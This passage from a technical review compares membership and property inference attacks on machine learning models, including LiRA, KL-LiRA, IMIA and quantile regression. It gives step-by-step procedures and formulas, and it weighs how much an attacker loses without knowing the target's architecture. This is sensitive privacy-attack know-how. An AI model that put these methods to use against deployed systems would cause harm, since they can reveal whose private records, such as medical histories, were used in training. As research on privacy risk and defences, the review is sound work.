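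Against conventionally trained targets, thresholds from shadow models worked almost as well. Against the better-trained ones, the result depended heavily on the version of LiRA. With a separate variance for each record, the standard deviation of the FPR across targets trained to resist overfitting was 14 times its average. A few targets with very high rates probably account for most of this variation, but an attacker would not know whether its target was one of them. With a shared variance, the FPR stayed close to the intended rate, and precision still exceeded 95% when one record in ten was a member and the developer had not used transfer learning. The realists' case is therefore stronger for targets built by transfer learning than for well-trained models in general.

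Jebreel and Sánchez gave every shadow model the same architecture as its target, so their results do not show how much copying the architecture exaggerates the risk. They do show that better training, thresholds from shadow models and realistic shares of members all weaken the attack or make its accusations less reliable. They also cite earlier work in which even mild mismatches between shadow and target models raised the false positive rate and thresholds transferred poorly between architectures, so a real attacker could do worse than their figures suggest.

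### Repeating the attack

Jebreel and Sánchez also checked whether LiRA flags the same CIFAR-10 images as vulnerable each time. They repeated the experiment 12 times with the same settings and different random seeds. At an FPR of 0.001%, any two runs shared about half of the images that either one flagged. The 12 runs flagged 4,833 different images in total, but all 12 flagged only 367 of them, or 7.6%.

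The researchers changed the architecture in only one run, replacing ResNet-18 with a wider network for both the shadow models and the targets, so the two still matched. When they added this run and three others with different settings, agreement across all 16 runs fell to 2.5%.

Results were more consistent when the researchers ranked the images by the gap between LiRA's typical score for models trained on an image and its typical score for models trained without it. The correlation between two runs' rankings averaged 0.83. Of the 500 highest-ranked images in one run, about 330 were also in the top 500 in another, and most of the rest stayed near the top. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by vulnerability than at identifying a small, stable set of vulnerable ones.

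This is a useful warning to a developer who wants to run LiRA once and remove or protect the records it flags, but it is less reassuring to the people whose records are in the training data. Each run trains new models, which may memorize different records, while an attacker only has to succeed against the one model the company deployed. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves say that the instability does not mean a particular deployed model is safe.

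### What practitioners say outsiders can access

Direct evidence about real attackers' knowledge is scarce. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what third parties could access. They concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker", although the conditions for all six types of attack they studied occurred in practice.

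Membership inference requires an outsider to send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Outsiders could do this with 37.3% of respondents' models. For a few of these models, the training data was also public, which makes an attack pointless. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, gave outsiders access to the inputs and outputs but not to the weights or training data. Another 25.1% of respondents gave outsiders no access to any of these.

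Many models also had a limit on queries. Respondents said that outsiders could send no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and an unlimited number in about 16%. A limit of 100 does not necessarily protect a particular person. Jebreel and Sánchez used 18 altered copies of each image, so an attacker could test five images that way with 90 queries. But the attacker would have few queries left for known non-members, which could help correct a threshold that the wrong architecture had distorted.

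Grosse and colleagues did not ask whether outsiders knew the architecture, so their survey can't establish how realistic that assumption is, though some of its answers are indirectly relevant. Outsiders could obtain the model, and presumably learn its architecture, in 7.7% of cases, but could not obtain it in 75.5%. However, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned models made by others. If the original model is public and the attacker can identify it, the attacker can learn much of the architecture.

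The survey dates from mid-2023 and over-represents Europe and other wealthy regions. It also covers only the forms of access that respondents knew about. An employee who leaks a design, or an attacker who works it out from the model's answers, would not appear in it.

### Exposed individuals and better attacks

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that the realists' averages hide the people at greatest risk. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Its average accuracy is only 50.05%.

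Low base rates also protect these people much less. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, LiRA almost always identified the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 image. If the false positive rate for that image was 0.1%, a positive result would be right about 91% of the time, even if the image had only a 1% chance of being a member beforehand. For the average member in the earlier example, the figure was 46%. Rezaei and Liu did not rule out that attacks work better on outliers.

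The other reply is that attacks come to need less computation and less information about the target. Bertran and colleagues described heavy computation and secrecy about the target as obstacles in order to introduce an attack that avoids both, since it trains a single model that need not resemble the target. They say the attack brings membership inference closer to being practical against large commercial models, and they describe this as a growing risk to privacy.

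An attacker can save a model's answers today and analyse them years later, when methods are better, computing is cheaper, or the architecture has leaked. The architecture would therefore have to stay secret for as long as the training records remain sensitive, which for a medical history may be a lifetime.

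## How much an attack loses when the shadow architecture is wrong

Researchers agree that shadow models work best when they share the target's architecture, but not on how much an attack loses when they don't. *ML-Leaks* found small losses in precision and recall. Several later experiments measured the loss at low false positive rates. In one, the attack found about a fifth fewer members than it would have with the matching architecture, and in another it found over nine-tenths fewer.

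### Networks from the same family

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with six networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Three were plain convolutional networks with 16, 32 and 64 filters, and three were Wide ResNets, which are ResNets with more filters in each layer, with widths of 1, 2 and 10. The researchers varied both the target's architecture and the attacker's guess, and trained 64 shadow models for each attack. They used the same optimizer and data augmentation for all six networks, so the attacker could be wrong only about the architecture. The TPR at 0.1% FPR was highest when the guess was right, but using a Wide ResNet of width 1 to attack one of width 2 barely lowered it.

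A wrong guess about data augmentation hurt the attack more. In this test, the target and shadow models were all Wide ResNets of width 10. The developer either left the training images unaltered or applied one of three increasingly strong sets of alterations.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked networks that someone else had trained on all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images. They trained 256 shadow models, each on 50,000 images drawn at random from the dataset's 60,000. Against a ResNet-34, the attack found about 5% of members at 0.1% FPR with matching shadow models and about 4% with either ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 shadow models. The researchers call this a minor drop. The attacker loses roughly one in five of the members a matched attack would have found, but this estimate is imprecise because both percentages are rounded and the test had only 10,000 non-members, so a 0.1% FPR is ten false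 positives.

The attacker had a lot of help in this test, because the shadow models used the same training code as the target and each trained on about five-sixths of the target's own training images. The result shows that using a similar architecture instead of the target's exact one weakens the attack only slightly when everything else about the attack is right.

### Crossing from one family to another

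Bertran and colleagues compared mismatches within and between architecture families. They used three plain convolutional networks, which differed in how many times they shrink the image, and four Wide ResNets with widths from 1 to 10. For each combination of target and shadow architecture, they attacked one target with four shadow models, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A mismatch within a family generally lowered LiRA's precision at 0.1% FPR only slightly, but the drop could be large when the target and shadow models came from different families.

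The steep drop reported with shadow models simpler than the target probably occurs because a small network cannot fit unusual records as closely as a large one. Shadow models trained with such a record (IN) and without it (OUT) then give it nearly the same confidence, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 whatever the target outputs. The attacker will miss the record even if the target has memorized it.

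Precision at a fixed FPR can make an attack's loss look smaller than it is. With equal numbers of members and non-members, precision at 0.1% FPR equals TPR / (TPR + 0.1%). In the main experiments by Bertran and colleagues, LiRA with four shadow models had a precision of 98.9% against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, which corresponds to a TPR of about 9%. If a wrong architecture made the attack miss half of the members it had found, precision would fall only to about 98%. If precision fell to 80%, the attack would have lost about 96% of them. A drop in precision described as "very little" could therefore correspond to a substantial loss of members, and a large drop could mean that the attack had almost stopped working.

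The paper that introduced RMIA, the attack that compares a record with many others from the population, reports a similar test on CIFAR-10. The target was always a Wide ResNet of width 2, and the attacker had only two shadow models, one IN and one OUT. Every attack tested did best when the shadow architecture was similar to the target's. RMIA stayed ahead of the others under a mismatch, and its lead in AUC grew by up to three percentage points. This fits the expectation that comparing records should partly protect an attack against mismatch.

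### The MobileNetV2 exception

In *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, found that attacks can sometimes lose little when the shadow and target models come from different architecture families. Their attack, RAPID, trains four reference models and subtracts their average score for a record from the target's score to correct for the record's difficulty. A small network, trained on a separate shadow model's scores to distinguish members from non-members, then combines the corrected and uncorrected scores.

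The tests of RAPID used four convolutional image networks with quite different designs: VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. The targets trained on CINIC-10, which adds images from a larger collection to CIFAR-10. The attacker's five models always shared one architecture, which was either the target's or one of the other three. RAPID did best when the architectures matched. A mismatch made it only slightly worse, unless MobileNetV2 was involved, in which case performance fell noticeably. Even with mismatched models, RAPID beat earlier attacks that used matching ones.

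He and colleagues suggest that MobileNetV2 is different because the number of channels (the separate pattern maps a layer produces) rises and then falls as an image passes through the network. They hope later work can explain the effect more clearly.

Their own accuracy figures suggest another explanation. On CINIC-10, MobileNetV2 classified 94.5% of its training images correctly, while the other three networks classified at least 99.8% correctly. If an attacker trains the scoring network on the outputs of a VGG16, which almost always classifies members correctly and with high confidence, it will misjudge many members of a MobileNetV2. The loss would then come from differences in how closely the networks fitted their training data, and architecture would matter only indirectly. The two explanations can be tested against each other on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs,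 where MobileNetV2 fitted its training data about as well as the others. If the degree of fit is the cause, a mismatch should do little harm there.

### Recommender systems

In a recommender system, the record is a user's whole history of ratings or purchases. An attacker can represent each item as a list of numbers and measure how far a user's recommendations are from that user's past choices. Members, whose data the system has used, tend to get recommendations close to their history, while non-members tend to get popular items. A shadow recommender provides examples of both groups.

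In *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, Chi, Zhang and colleagues tested two existing attacks of this kind when the attacker knew neither the target's architecture nor its data. They used five recommender systems and three datasets, covering film ratings, beauty products and groceries. They ran each attack on all 15 combinations of system and dataset, with two different shadow recommenders for each combination, for a total of 60 tests.

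Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The attacks were at most 55% accurate in 30 of the 60 tests and more than 85% accurate in 16. Earlier work had reported that one of these attacks was nearly 100% accurate against a classic type of recommender trained on the film ratings when the shadow recommender matched the target. The same attack was 50% accurate when the shadow recommender's architecture and data were both wrong.

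The shadow recommender had both the wrong architecture and the wrong data in every test, so the separate effect of each error is unknown. However, some pairs of tests used the same data with different shadow architectures. In one pair, the target was a system called Caser, trained on beauty products, and both shadow recommenders were trained on film ratings. One of the attacks was 51.9% accurate with a shadow recommender called BERT4Rec and 91.6% accurate with one called GRU4Rec, a difference of about 40 percentage points between two wrong architectures. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would have no obvious way to tell in advance which of them would work.

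Many of the failed attacks labelled almost every user a member. For example, the attack that scored 50% on film ratings flagged practically all members and all non-members. This could be a threshold error, which an attacker with some known non-members could largely repair, but a ranking error could produce the same accuracy.

### Fine-tuned models

Pradhan and colleagues measured the largest loss at a low false positive rate. They studied image classifiers built from a public network already trained on a large collection of photographs. The developer freezes this network and trains only a new last layer on a small private dataset. Their two main base networks were ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 23.5 million parameters, and ViT-B, a Vision Transformer with 85.8 million. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another, so its design is very different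 from a convolutional network's.

The private data consisted of 50 or 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The attacker trained 128 shadow models, and the researchers repeated each attack ten times with new shadow datasets.

When the shadow models had a different architecture from the target's, the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell by nearly 93%. If an attack with the right architecture found 20% of members, a loss of that size would leave it finding about 1.4%. The effect was strongest at low false positive rates.

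The attacker had to choose hyperparameters without knowing the target's in both conditions, so that handicap does not explain the difference. On its own, it also hurt the attack less than the wrong architecture did. With the right architecture, the attack kept a quarter of the TPR it had with the target's true hyperparameters, even when the attacker used the weaker of the two methods described earlier and chose hyperparameters for the shadow models' accuracy. With the wrong architecture, choosing them to match the target's losses still found 75% more members than choosing them for accuracy, but the gain was far too small to make up for the mismatch.

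The loss was probably so large because the network was frozen. A frozen network turns each image into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and the last layer learns only from those. An image may have unusual features in a ResNet-50, so that the last layer has to memorize it, but ordinary features in ViT-B. Different images would then be hard for the two networks, which produces ranking errors. The attacker cannot correct this by training the last layer differently, because the features are fixed. Two networks trained from scratch on similar images learn their features from those images, and the same images may be hard for both.

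In this experiment, choosing the wrong architecture also meant choosing the wrong pretrained weights, because each base network came with its own. An attacker who correctly guessed that the target was a ResNet-50, but started from a copy pretrained on other images, might also lose a lot. Pradhan and colleagues did not test that case, so their result is best read as how much an attack loses when the attacker doesn't know which public model the developer started from.

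It also applies only to fine-tuning of the last layer, which was all the developer trained in the mismatch test. In some of the other experiments, the developer also trained small adapters throughout the network, but the shadow models always matched. If a developer fine-tunes all of the weights, the features can change to suit the private data, and using the wrong base network could affect the attack differently.

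The paper also attacks models trained from scratch, but only with shadow models of the correct architecture. The researchers trained 100 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and attacked each with 99 shadow models, varying only what the attacker knew about the hyperparameters. The 93% loss therefore does not contradict the small losses that Carlini and colleagues found for similar networks trained from scratch.

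### The results side by side

| Study | Target models | Wrong shadow models | Number of shadow models | Measure | Effect of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, own targets | Wide ResNet of width 2, from scratch | Wide ResNet of width 1 | 64 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Minimal |
| Carlini and colleagues, public targets | ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 | 256 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | From 5% to 4% |
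| Bertran and colleagues | Plain convolutional networks and Wide ResNets, from scratch | Others from the same list | 4 | Precision at 0.1% FPR | Very small within a family, sometimes large between families |
| RMIA's developers | Wide ResNet of width 2, from scratch | Plain convolutional networks and other Wide ResNets | 2 | ROC curve and AUC | All attacks weaker; RMIA's lead grew by up to 3 points of AUC |
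| He and colleagues | VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 | Others from the same list | 1, plus 4 reference models | General attack performance | Small, except with MobileNetV2 |
| Chi and colleagues | Five recommender systems | Others from the same list, with the wrong data too | 1 | Accuracy | 55% or lower in half of the tests, above 85% in about a quarter |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Last layer trained on a frozen base network | Same, on a different base network | 128 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Nearly 93% lower |

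### Why the losses differ

How much the two architectures differ explains part of the variation in these losses. The smallest losses came from swapping one ResNet for another, and the largest loss at a low FPR came from tests that used a convolutional network and a transformer. But family is only a rough guide to how much two architectures differ. VGG16 and DenseNet-121 belong to different families, yet RAPID lost little performance when the shadow model used one and the target used the other. The attacker needs the same records to be difficult for both networks, and both networks to fit them about as closely. Networks from the same family usually meet both conditions, but networks from different families may not.

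Relative size matters because a network's size affects how closely it can fit individual records. Carlini and colleagues found that larger networks leaked more in both of the families they tested. A shadow model much smaller than the target will therefore tend to understate the difference that training on a record makes. In the ResNet-34 test, however, the shallower ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50 weakened the attack by about the same amount. Size may matter only when the difference is larger, as it was between the narrowest and widest networks that Bertran and colleagues used.

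Overfitting can hide the cost of a mismatch. The earlier formulas, in which d is the distance between the IN and OUT means, show how. If the shadow models' random errors from record to record have a standard deviation of s, the effective distance falls to:

d / √(1 + s²)

The table shows the effect of the same errors, with s = 1, on targets that leak to different degrees.

| d | TPR at 0.1% FPR, accurate shadow models | TPR with errors | Share of identified members lost | AUC, accurate | AUC with errors |
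|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 4.7% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 82% | 40% | 52% | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.999 |

An attacker can make large errors and still find most members if the target has thoroughly memorized its training data. The early tests that found architecture unimportant mostly used such targets. He and colleagues also attacked heavily overfitted networks. Three of the four classified nearly 100% of their training images correctly but only about 80% of new ones. The small losses that He and colleagues found might have been larger against less overfitted targets.

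However, the gap between training and test accuracy is not a reliable measure of d. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 networks with identical gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable to LiRA as another. To find out whether overfitting has hidden the loss from a mismatch, a researcher can instead check how well the matched attack performs.

The same loss can look mild or disastrous depending on the measure. If d is 2 and errors in the shadow models cut the TPR at 0.1% FPR by 93%, from 14% to about 1%, the same formulas give a fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.70. An AUC of 0.70 still suggests a working attack, and it is close to what LiRA achieves on CIFAR-10 with a matching architecture. This conversion is only an illustration, because real records differ in how exposed they are. But it shows that two researchers could run the same experiment and disagree about whether architecture matters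 if one reports AUC and the other reports TPR at 0.1% FPR.

A mismatch also appears to do less damage when the attacker uses few shadow models, because the matched attack is weaker too. With only two OUT models, the estimate of each record's mean is poor even without a mismatch. In the example with d = 2 and s = 1, an attacker with 64 OUT models loses 66% of the identified members to the mismatch, while one with two OUT models loses 53%, though the second attacker still finds fewer members in total. Bertran and colleagues and RMIA's developers both used very few shadow models in their mismatch tests, so their results may understate the loss for an attacker who can train many.

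The tests also differ in whether they count threshold errors. A TPR at a fixed FPR leaves them out, so the 93% loss that Pradhan and colleagues measured and the small loss against ResNet-34 consist of ranking errors. In practice, the attacker would probably also set the wrong threshold. An outsider who set it with ResNet-18 shadow models might find 4% of members, but at an FPR well above or below 0.1%. The recommender tests did count threshold errors, because the attack classifier had to use a boundary it had learned from the shadow recommender, as it would in a real attack. Many of those attacks collapsed.

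These differences explain most of the apparent disagreement. When the target was trained from scratch, an attacker who uses a similar network and the same training recipe can expect to keep most of a matched attack's strength. This supports the view that the exact architecture hardly matters. When the target is a new layer on a frozen public network, the attacker has to find the right public network, and a test that provides it greatly overstates what an outsider who doesn't know it could do with LiRA. The evidence is thinnest for cases in between, such as a fully fine-tuned network attacked with shadow models from another base.

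### Property inference

Researchers have also tested wrong architectures in property inference, where the attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole training set, such as its proportion of women. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as choosing between two possible training distributions, for example one with 50% women and one with 20%. The attacker has data from the same general population and can sample it to imitate either distribution.

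Their attack uses shadow models as follows:

1. The attacker trains one set of models on data with 50% women and another set on data with 20%.

2. The attacker queries the target and all of these models with the same records, half of them drawn from each distribution.

3. For each shadow model N, the attacker measures how far its predictions are from those of the target M, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one record, this is the sum over all classes c of N_c × log(N_c / M_c), where N_c and M_c are the probabilities the two models give to class c. The attacker averages it over the records.

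4. The attacker compares every model in one set with every model in the other, adds up the differences in divergence, and chooses the proportion whose models are closer to the target overall.

When the shadow models had the same architecture as the target, this attack could distinguish training data with 50% women from training data with 20%. Its accuracy was 89.8% against a classifier that predicts income from census data and 89.3% against one that predicts surgical procedures from hospital records. Suri and colleagues also express leakage as the number of records someone would have to see from the training distribution to do equally well. That number was about two for both classifiers and about 20 for one that estimates age from X-rays of hands.

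They criticize earlier work for giving the attacker full knowledge of the training environment even in supposedly black-box tests. The measured risk varied widely when they stopped assuming that the attacker knew the architecture, and also when the attacker and the developer no longer shared a feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns inputs into features. In one test without a shared extractor, the developer trained a convolutional network on photographs of faces from scratch, while the attacker put a small classifier on top of FaceNet, a pretrained face-recognition network. The attacker's models were about 82% accurate at the task, compared with about 92% for networks trained from scratch. Hiding the confidence values did not reliably protect the target, since attacks could still succeed when it returned only labels.

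Property inference might withstand a wrong architecture better than membership inference does, because it averages over many records, so errors on individual records partly cancel out. The attacker also compares two sets of shadow models that share the same wrong architecture, but how much this helps depends on how evenly the architecture affects the two sets. Suppose the average divergence from the target is 0.08 for matched models trained on the right proportion and 0.10 for those trained on the wrong one. If a different architecture adds 0.30 to both, the figures become 0.38 and 0.40, and the attacker still chooses correctly. If it adds 0.33 to the first and 0.30 to the second, they become 0.41 and 0.40, and the attacker chooses the wrong proportion. A slight unevenness can change the result because the signal is small compared with the difference between architectures, which could explain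 why the risk varied so much.

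## Whether an attacker can replace knowledge of the architecture

An attacker who does not know the target's architecture can still query the target, and its outputs depend partly on that architecture. The attacker can use these outputs to choose training settings for shadow models, train models that copy the target, predict how confident the target should be about a record it was not trained on, or infer parts of the architecture. Querying can replace knowledge of the hyperparameters almost completely, and it also appears to replace much of the knowledge of the architecture when the developer trained the target from scratch. The evidence is weaker when the developer trained a new layer on top of a frozen public network, which is the case where using the wrong architecture weakens the attack most.

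### Choosing training settings by the target's behaviour

Pradhan and colleagues developed KL-LiRA, a method that matches the shadow models' losses to the target's. They designed it for an attacker who knows the target's architecture but not its hyperparameters.

1. The attacker prepares M shadow datasets and picks C of them at random. On each of these, the attacker tries T combinations of hyperparameters and keeps the most accurate one. This gives C candidate combinations.

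2. For each candidate, the attacker trains shadow models on N of the shadow datasets.

3. The attacker queries the target and each shadow model with the records in that shadow model's dataset, and calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of each model's losses across the records.

4. The attacker measures how far apart the two sets of losses are with the KL divergence. For two Gaussians, the formula is:

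KL = ½ × [(μ_shadow − μ_target)² / σ²_shadow + σ²_target / σ²_shadow − ln(σ²_target / σ²_shadow) − 1]

5. The attacker averages this over the N shadow models, keeps the candidate with the lowest average, trains the rest of the shadow models with it and runs LiRA as usual.

The divergence is zero when both the means and the variances match. Suppose the target's losses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker has three candidates.

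| Candidate | Mean loss | Standard deviation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1 | 0.13 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.32 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

The attacker would choose A, even though B and C have exactly the right mean.

This works almost as well as knowing the true hyperparameters, whereas choosing them for accuracy keeps only 25% of LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that hiding the hyperparameters gives an ordinary model no extra privacy.

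That conclusion is a little too broad. In most of the tests, the attacker had to find only the learning rate and the batch size. When the attacker also had to guess the number of passes over the data, anywhere from 1 to 200, KL-LiRA found clearly fewer members. It also did somewhat worse than LiRA against models trained with differential privacy, and in one test on a ResNet-50 trained without it, KL-LiRA's TPR was 88% of LiRA's.

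A second difference also confounds the comparison with the accuracy method. KL-LiRA uses one combination of hyperparameters for every shadow model, while the accuracy method searches again for each shadow dataset, so its shadow models can have different settings. This makes their outputs vary more, and the IN and OUT curves overlap. Pradhan and colleagues suspect that this variation explains the accuracy method's poor results. If so, an attacker who found one accurate combination and used it throughout might recover some of the lost performance without comparing any losses with the target's.

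The number of models the attacker has to train for KL-LiRA is:

C × T + C × (N − 1) + M − N

With 20 trials per search, 16 candidates and one model per candidate were enough to match a much larger search. An attack with 128 shadow models then requires training 16 × 20 + 16 × 0 + 128 − 1 = 447 models. The first term is the search for candidates. The second is the extra models for comparing them, which is zero here because the search already supplies one model per candidate. The remaining 128 − 1 are the shadow models still needed to complete the set. LiRA with known hyperparameters needs 128 models, and the accuracy method needs 128 × 20 = 2,560.

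Not knowing the hyperparameters therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about 3.5. For an attack with 256 shadow models, the paper estimates about 1,000 models or more, but the formula gives 575 with the same settings. The extra training is a small burden if each model is a single layer on top of a frozen network, but prohibitive if each is a large network trained from scratch.

KL-LiRA may also depend on overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data. Step 3 uses the shadow model's losses on records it trained on. In the experiments, this overlap meant that the target had trained on many of the same records. If an outsider's data did not overlap at all, the attacker would compare the shadow model's losses on records it had trained on with the target's losses on records it had not, and might then favour hyperparameters that overfit too little. Pradhan and colleagues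 leave open how well the method works with separate data.

### Treating the architecture as one more setting

KL-LiRA assumes the architecture is known, but an attacker could run the search for several architectures and keep the best match overall. With five architectures and the settings above, the attacker would train 5 × 320 = 1,600 models to find the best combination and 127 more to complete the set. The total of 1,727 is about four times as many as with a known architecture. Pradhan and colleagues did not test whether such a search would pick the right architecture.

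Matching losses by KL divergence may not replace knowledge of the architecture, because the KL divergence compares the losses as a whole, while LiRA depends on the target's confidence in each record. Suppose the target typically gives a logit of 1 to dark photographs it wasn't trained on and 3 to bright ones, while a shadow model with the wrong architecture does the reverse. If half of the photographs are dark, the two models' losses have the same mean and variance, and the KL divergence between them is zero. The attacker would see a perfect match but misjudge every photograph.

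KL-LiRA's 93% loss with the wrong base network suggests the same thing, although the right network might have matched the target's losses noticeably better if it had also been a candidate.

### Relabelling the attacker's data

An attacker can also bring information from the target into the shadow models during training. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, did this with a target that returns only its predicted label. In their "transfer attack", the attacker queries the target with each record in a shadow dataset, replaces the record's true label with the target's prediction, and trains a shadow model on the result. The attacker then measures the shadow model's loss on the record of interest and declares it a member if the loss is low.

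The attacker does not need to include that record in their training data or in the queries for relabelling. The attack works because the target's training records influence the labels it gives to similar records, and the shadow model learns from those labels. Against one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for a baseline that guesses "member" whenever the target classifies a record correctly.

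Li and Zhang assume the attacker knows that the task calls for a convolutional network but not its exact design. They attacked a CIFAR-100 network with 3.84 million parameters, using shadow models that ranged from 0.86 million to nearly 5 million. They also varied the shadow dataset from 5,000 to 42,000 images. The AUC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 in every case, and they concluded that the attack is robust even when the shadow model differs a lot from the target.

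The test does not support such a strong conclusion. On CIFAR-100, the transfer attack generally did no better than the baseline, which uses no shadow model, so the shadow model may have contributed too little for its size to matter much. An AUC of 0.8 also does not determine how many members the attack would find at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Their second attack uses no shadow models. The attacker alters an image step by step until the target's label changes, and infers that the image was in the training set if the alteration needed is large. Members tend to lie further from the boundary between two classes because training pushes the model to classify them confidently. This "boundary attack" requires neither knowledge of the architecture nor a shadow dataset, but the attacker has to query the target repeatedly for each image.

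### From distillation to imitation

When the target returns confidence values, the attacker can train a model to reproduce all of them, which is the standard form of distillation. The values contain more information than a label. For example, if a network gives a photograph 60% for "cat" and 35% for "dog", the photograph is hard for that network to classify. An attacker with the wrong architecture doesn't know which records are hard for the target. A shadow model trained on the confidence values for many photographs could learn this, even if its own architecture would otherwise have made different records hard.

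Standard distillation has produced mixed results. Du and colleagues tested GLiRA, which replaces LiRA's independent OUT models with distilled ones, in a setting where the attacker knew the target's architecture. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found more members than offline LiRA against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, but fewer against a VGG16 or a DenseNet-121 trained on the same images.

Trajectory-MIA, another attack in this group, distils both the target and a shadow model and tracks how the loss on each record changes during distillation. Bai and colleagues tested it against classifiers with a new last layer on a frozen Vision Transformer. With 32 training images per class from CIFAR-100, it found 36% of members at a 0.1% FPR using only three extra models, while LiRA found 39% using 64 shadow models. With 128 images per class from CIFAR-10, it found almost none, while LiRA found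 6%. Distillation can therefore sometimes save the attacker a lot of computation. The shadow model had the same architecture as the target, however, so these tests do not show whether distillation makes up for a wrong one.

The Imitative Membership Inference Attack (IMIA) by Du and colleagues adapts distillation to membership inference. Its offline form works as follows:

1. The attacker queries the target with all of the attack data. From each class, the attacker sets aside the 100 records on which the target's loss is lowest, called pivots.

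2. The attacker trains a new network to reproduce the target's outputs on a random sample of the attack data. The target did not train on these records, so the network learns how the target responds to non-members. This is an imitative OUT model.

3. The attacker trains the same network further on the pivots, now with their true labels. This produces an imitative IN model, which responds to the pivots as a model responds to its own training records.

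4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 to get ten pairs of models.

5. To test a record, the attacker calculates its score from the target, s, which is the log of the confidence in the correct class minus the log of the highest confidence in a wrong class. The attacker also averages the OUT models' scores for the record (m_out) and the IN models' scores for pivots of the same class (m_in), and computes:

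Λ = (s − m_out)² − (s − m_in)²

A positive Λ means the target's score is closer to the IN average. If m_out is 2, m_in is 4 and the target's score is 3.5, then Λ = 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, which suggests membership. Ten pairs of models are enough partly because the attacker doesn't estimate variances.

In step 2, the network minimizes the squared difference between its log-confidence and the target's, summed over the classes. The correct class and the most likely wrong class get more weight because the score in step 5 depends on them. With 100 classes, each of those two has 11 times the weight of any other class.

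The table gives results for offline attacks on a ResNet-50 for the two image datasets and on a fully connected network for the shopping records. PMIA, from *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, was the strongest earlier attack in this comparison. It uses the shadow models' training records as stand-ins for the record being tested.

| Attack | Models trained | Hours on CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, shopping records |
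|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 256 | 142 | 0.94% | 2.71% | 0.06% |
| GLiRA | 128 | 73 | 0.90% | 3.88% | 0.35% |
| PMIA | 256 | 143 | 1.84% | 5.01% | 2.28% |
| IMIA | 10 pairs | 7 | 3.42% | 7.32% | 9.54% |

IMIA's lead was smaller in the online setting, where the attacker can train IN models on the records under test. On CIFAR-100, it found 19.8% of members and LiRA found 18.0%. Imitation therefore helps more when the attacker cannot train on those records beforehand.

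Du and colleagues also replaced the imitative models with other kinds while leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. On CIFAR-10 in the offline setting, the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 3.42% with imitation, 2.46% with standard distillation and 1.46% with ordinary shadow models. When the imitative models learned only from the target's labels, it was 2.03%. Most of the gain thus comes from the target's outputs, and a large part of it requires the confidence values. (These figures come from a version of the attack in which the network imitates the target from the start. In the version for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Du and colleagues first train it in the ordinary way for a while, and start the IN models from that point.)

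Du and colleagues ran the test most relevant to an attacker who doesn't know the architecture. On CIFAR-100, they used imitative models with different architectures from the target's and report "only a slight drop in performance." They explain that copying the target's outputs gives the models similar prediction patterns whatever their structure. This is plausible, because the models learn from the target which records are hard.

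The result does not cover the hardest case, in which the target is a new layer trained on a frozen base network. The CIFAR-100 targets were trained from scratch and heavily overfitted. The ResNet-50 classified 99.4% of its training images correctly but only 68.9% of new ones. Even LiRA can lose little from an architecture mismatch against such targets. A stronger test would attack the frozen-network target using imitative models with the wrong base network. These models would have to learn, from the target's outputs alone, which images have unusual features in a network the attacker does not have.

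Imitation also requires thousands of records from the right population, and the attacker has to query the target with them, so a limit of 100 queries would rule it out. When Du and colleagues gave the attacker images from a different source than the target's, the attack weakened noticeably, especially at a 0.1% false positive rate. They attribute this to imitative models learning less from such images about how the target behaves on its own kind of data. An attacker can thus use more queries and suitable data in place of knowledge of the architecture, but needs one or the other.

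### Predicting the threshold directly

Bertran and colleagues removed the shadow models. Their attack is based on quantile regression, which predicts a value that an outcome will exceed only a chosen share of the time. LiRA uses OUT models to work out how confident the target would have to be in a record to arouse suspicion. Quantile regression learns to predict that threshold from the record itself:

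1. The attacker collects records that were not in the target's training data and queries the target with them. For each one, the attacker notes a score that measures the target's confidence in the correct class.

2. The attacker chooses a false positive rate α and trains one model to predict, from a record alone, the threshold q that a non-member's score should exceed with probability α.

3. The attacker queries the target with the record of interest and declares it a member if the score is at least q.

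The model in step 2 learns by minimizing the "pinball loss". For a record with score s and predicted threshold q, this is:

max{α × (q − s), (1 − α) × (s − q)}

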